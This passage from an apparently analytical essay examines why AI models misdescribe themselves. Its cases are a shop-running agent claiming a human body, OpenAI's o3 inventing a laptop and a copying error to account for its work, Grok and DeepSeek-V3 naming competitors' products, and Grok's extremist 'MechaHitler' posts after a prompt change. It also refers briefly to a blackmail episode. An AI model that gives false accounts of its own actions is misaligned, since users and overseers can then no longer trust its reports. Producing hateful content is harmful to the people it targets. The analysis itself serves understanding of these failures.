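The instructions partly explain this. They began by describing the model as the owner of a vending machine and gave it a name, an email address and a home office. Such a person would normally have a body and could well own a blazer. But the same instructions described it as a digital agent that should hire people for physical work, so its assigned role was not simply that of a human.

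Running for a long time may have made the episode worse. Once the model had written that it had visited an address, a later claim that it could deliver goods was at least consistent with that, much as a chatbot playing twenty questions gives answers that fit its earlier ones. The setup was also somewhat deceptive, since the model had been told it was using email but was actually using Slack. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

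Inherited characters still explain where the details came from, which the instructions and the long conversation do not. The published part of the instructions doesn't mention a blazer, and the address must have come from text about *The Simpsons*. Most likely, the instructions suggested a human shopkeeper, and details such as the blazer came from pretraining. This explanation is based on one episode in one shop, however, and nobody has published a rerun with the word "owner" removed.

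In a third example, Chowdhury and colleagues at the research group Transluce tested a version of OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025. The model wrote that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro, outside the chat. It also wrote that it had made a mistake because it miscopied by hand a number that had wrapped onto a second line of the screen.

People on programming forums often write that they ran something on their laptop, and they make copying errors. Pretraining therefore explains well why the model mentioned a laptop and blamed a copying error, but less well why it made an excuse at all. Chowdhury and colleagues pointed out that o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asked how it had found a number, the model had no record of the method but still had to produce an answer. Training that rewarded correct final answers may also have done little to discourage false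 accounts of how the model reached them.

These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If the missing record is the main problem, giving the model its earlier reasoning should eliminate most of the invented laptops. If the Assistant has a lasting tendency to present itself as a human programmer, it should keep mentioning laptops even when it can see what it did.

### Assistants that give another company's name

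Some assistants have claimed to be a competitor's product. In December 2023, soon after its release, xAI's chatbot Grok refused a user's request on the grounds that doing so would break OpenAI's policy. In December 2024, users found that DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, often called itself ChatGPT. One user asked it eight times and got that answer five times.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said Grok made this mistake because the web was full of ChatGPT's output and xAI had accidentally picked some of it up. If so, Grok learned to imitate a chatbot's writing. People have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT's replies online, and for a while it was by far the best-known assistant, so "ChatGPT" is a likely name for a model to produce when it continues a dialogue in which an AI introduces itself.

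An assistant could also learn the wrong name more directly, because developers often train models on other models' replies, which can include statements about who wrote them. A developer that removes these statements less carefully than the Olmo 3 team did could teach its assistant the wrong name even if the pretraining text contained no chatbot transcripts. We can't tell from the wrong name alone whether the assistant learned it from pretraining text or from another model's replies, or whether the developer used those replies on purpose.

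In either case, a simpler cause is a gap in post-training. A model must learn who made it as it learns any other fact, and the relevant examples can be very rare, as they were for Olmo 3. The model may give the most common name in its training text if the developer includes too few of these examples, or if a user runs it without the system prompt that normally states its name.

An assistant calling itself by another model's name is better evidence than the blazer example that training text can change how an assistant describes itself. The claim is specific and false, it keeps recurring, and the developer has good reason not to want it. But it is weak evidence of changes beyond self-description. The name alone is no reason to expect a model that calls itself ChatGPT to promote OpenAI's interests, though the model may also share ChatGPT's habits of phrasing or refusal, which researchers could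 check by comparing the two models' replies.

### Grok's extremist posts

Grok also replies publicly to users on X. On 8 July 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler in some of these replies, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of an enemy in a 1992 video game. From the posts alone, a reader could reasonably have blamed its training, since X contains plenty of extremist writing and xAI has access to all of it.

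xAI gave a different explanation in a public apology on 12 July. It said that the cause was a change to the software that prepares Grok's input, and that the underlying language model was not responsible. For 16 hours, this software had included outdated instructions. They told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending politically correct people, to reply like a human, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, the instructions led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its usual values, and to go along with earlier posts in a thread even when those were hateful. The company removed the instructions and apologised.

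xAI had an interest in blaming a faulty instruction, because that is easier to fix than a faulty model. A successful fix doesn't prove the cause here either. Still, the timing makes xAI's account more convincing than Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail. If the model's weights stayed the same, as xAI says, training cannot explain why the behaviour began when it did. Anthropic had no comparable instruction to add and remove.

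Training could still explain why the instructions had such an extreme effect. Many people could follow instructions to be blunt and match a conversation's tone without praising Hitler. The model must already have been able to write as an extremist, and its post-training evidently did not prevent the Assistant from doing so when the prompt encouraged it. Researchers would need to give the same instructions and threads to other companies' models to find out how much of the problem was specific to Grok. xAI's account does not include this comparison.

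The incident is also a warning to anyone studying a community's influence that a habit may come from the prompt rather than from training. If the repair forum installed an ordinary assistant and told it to match the tone of each thread, the assistant might start complaining about binners after reading a few posts by Oldspanner, even though nobody had trained it on the forum. Deleting the instruction and the earlier posts would show whether the habit came from the prompt. Outsiders often can't run this test on a commercial product because they can't see or change the full prompt.

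A few days later, xAI explained a related problem in Grok 4, its newest model at the time. When some users asked for its surname, Grok 4, which has none, searched the web, found jokes about the July posts, and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". The model took the name from pages it read while answering, but to the user this looked the same as something learned in training. Later models may well learn the name in training, because the jokes are now part of the web text that developers train on.
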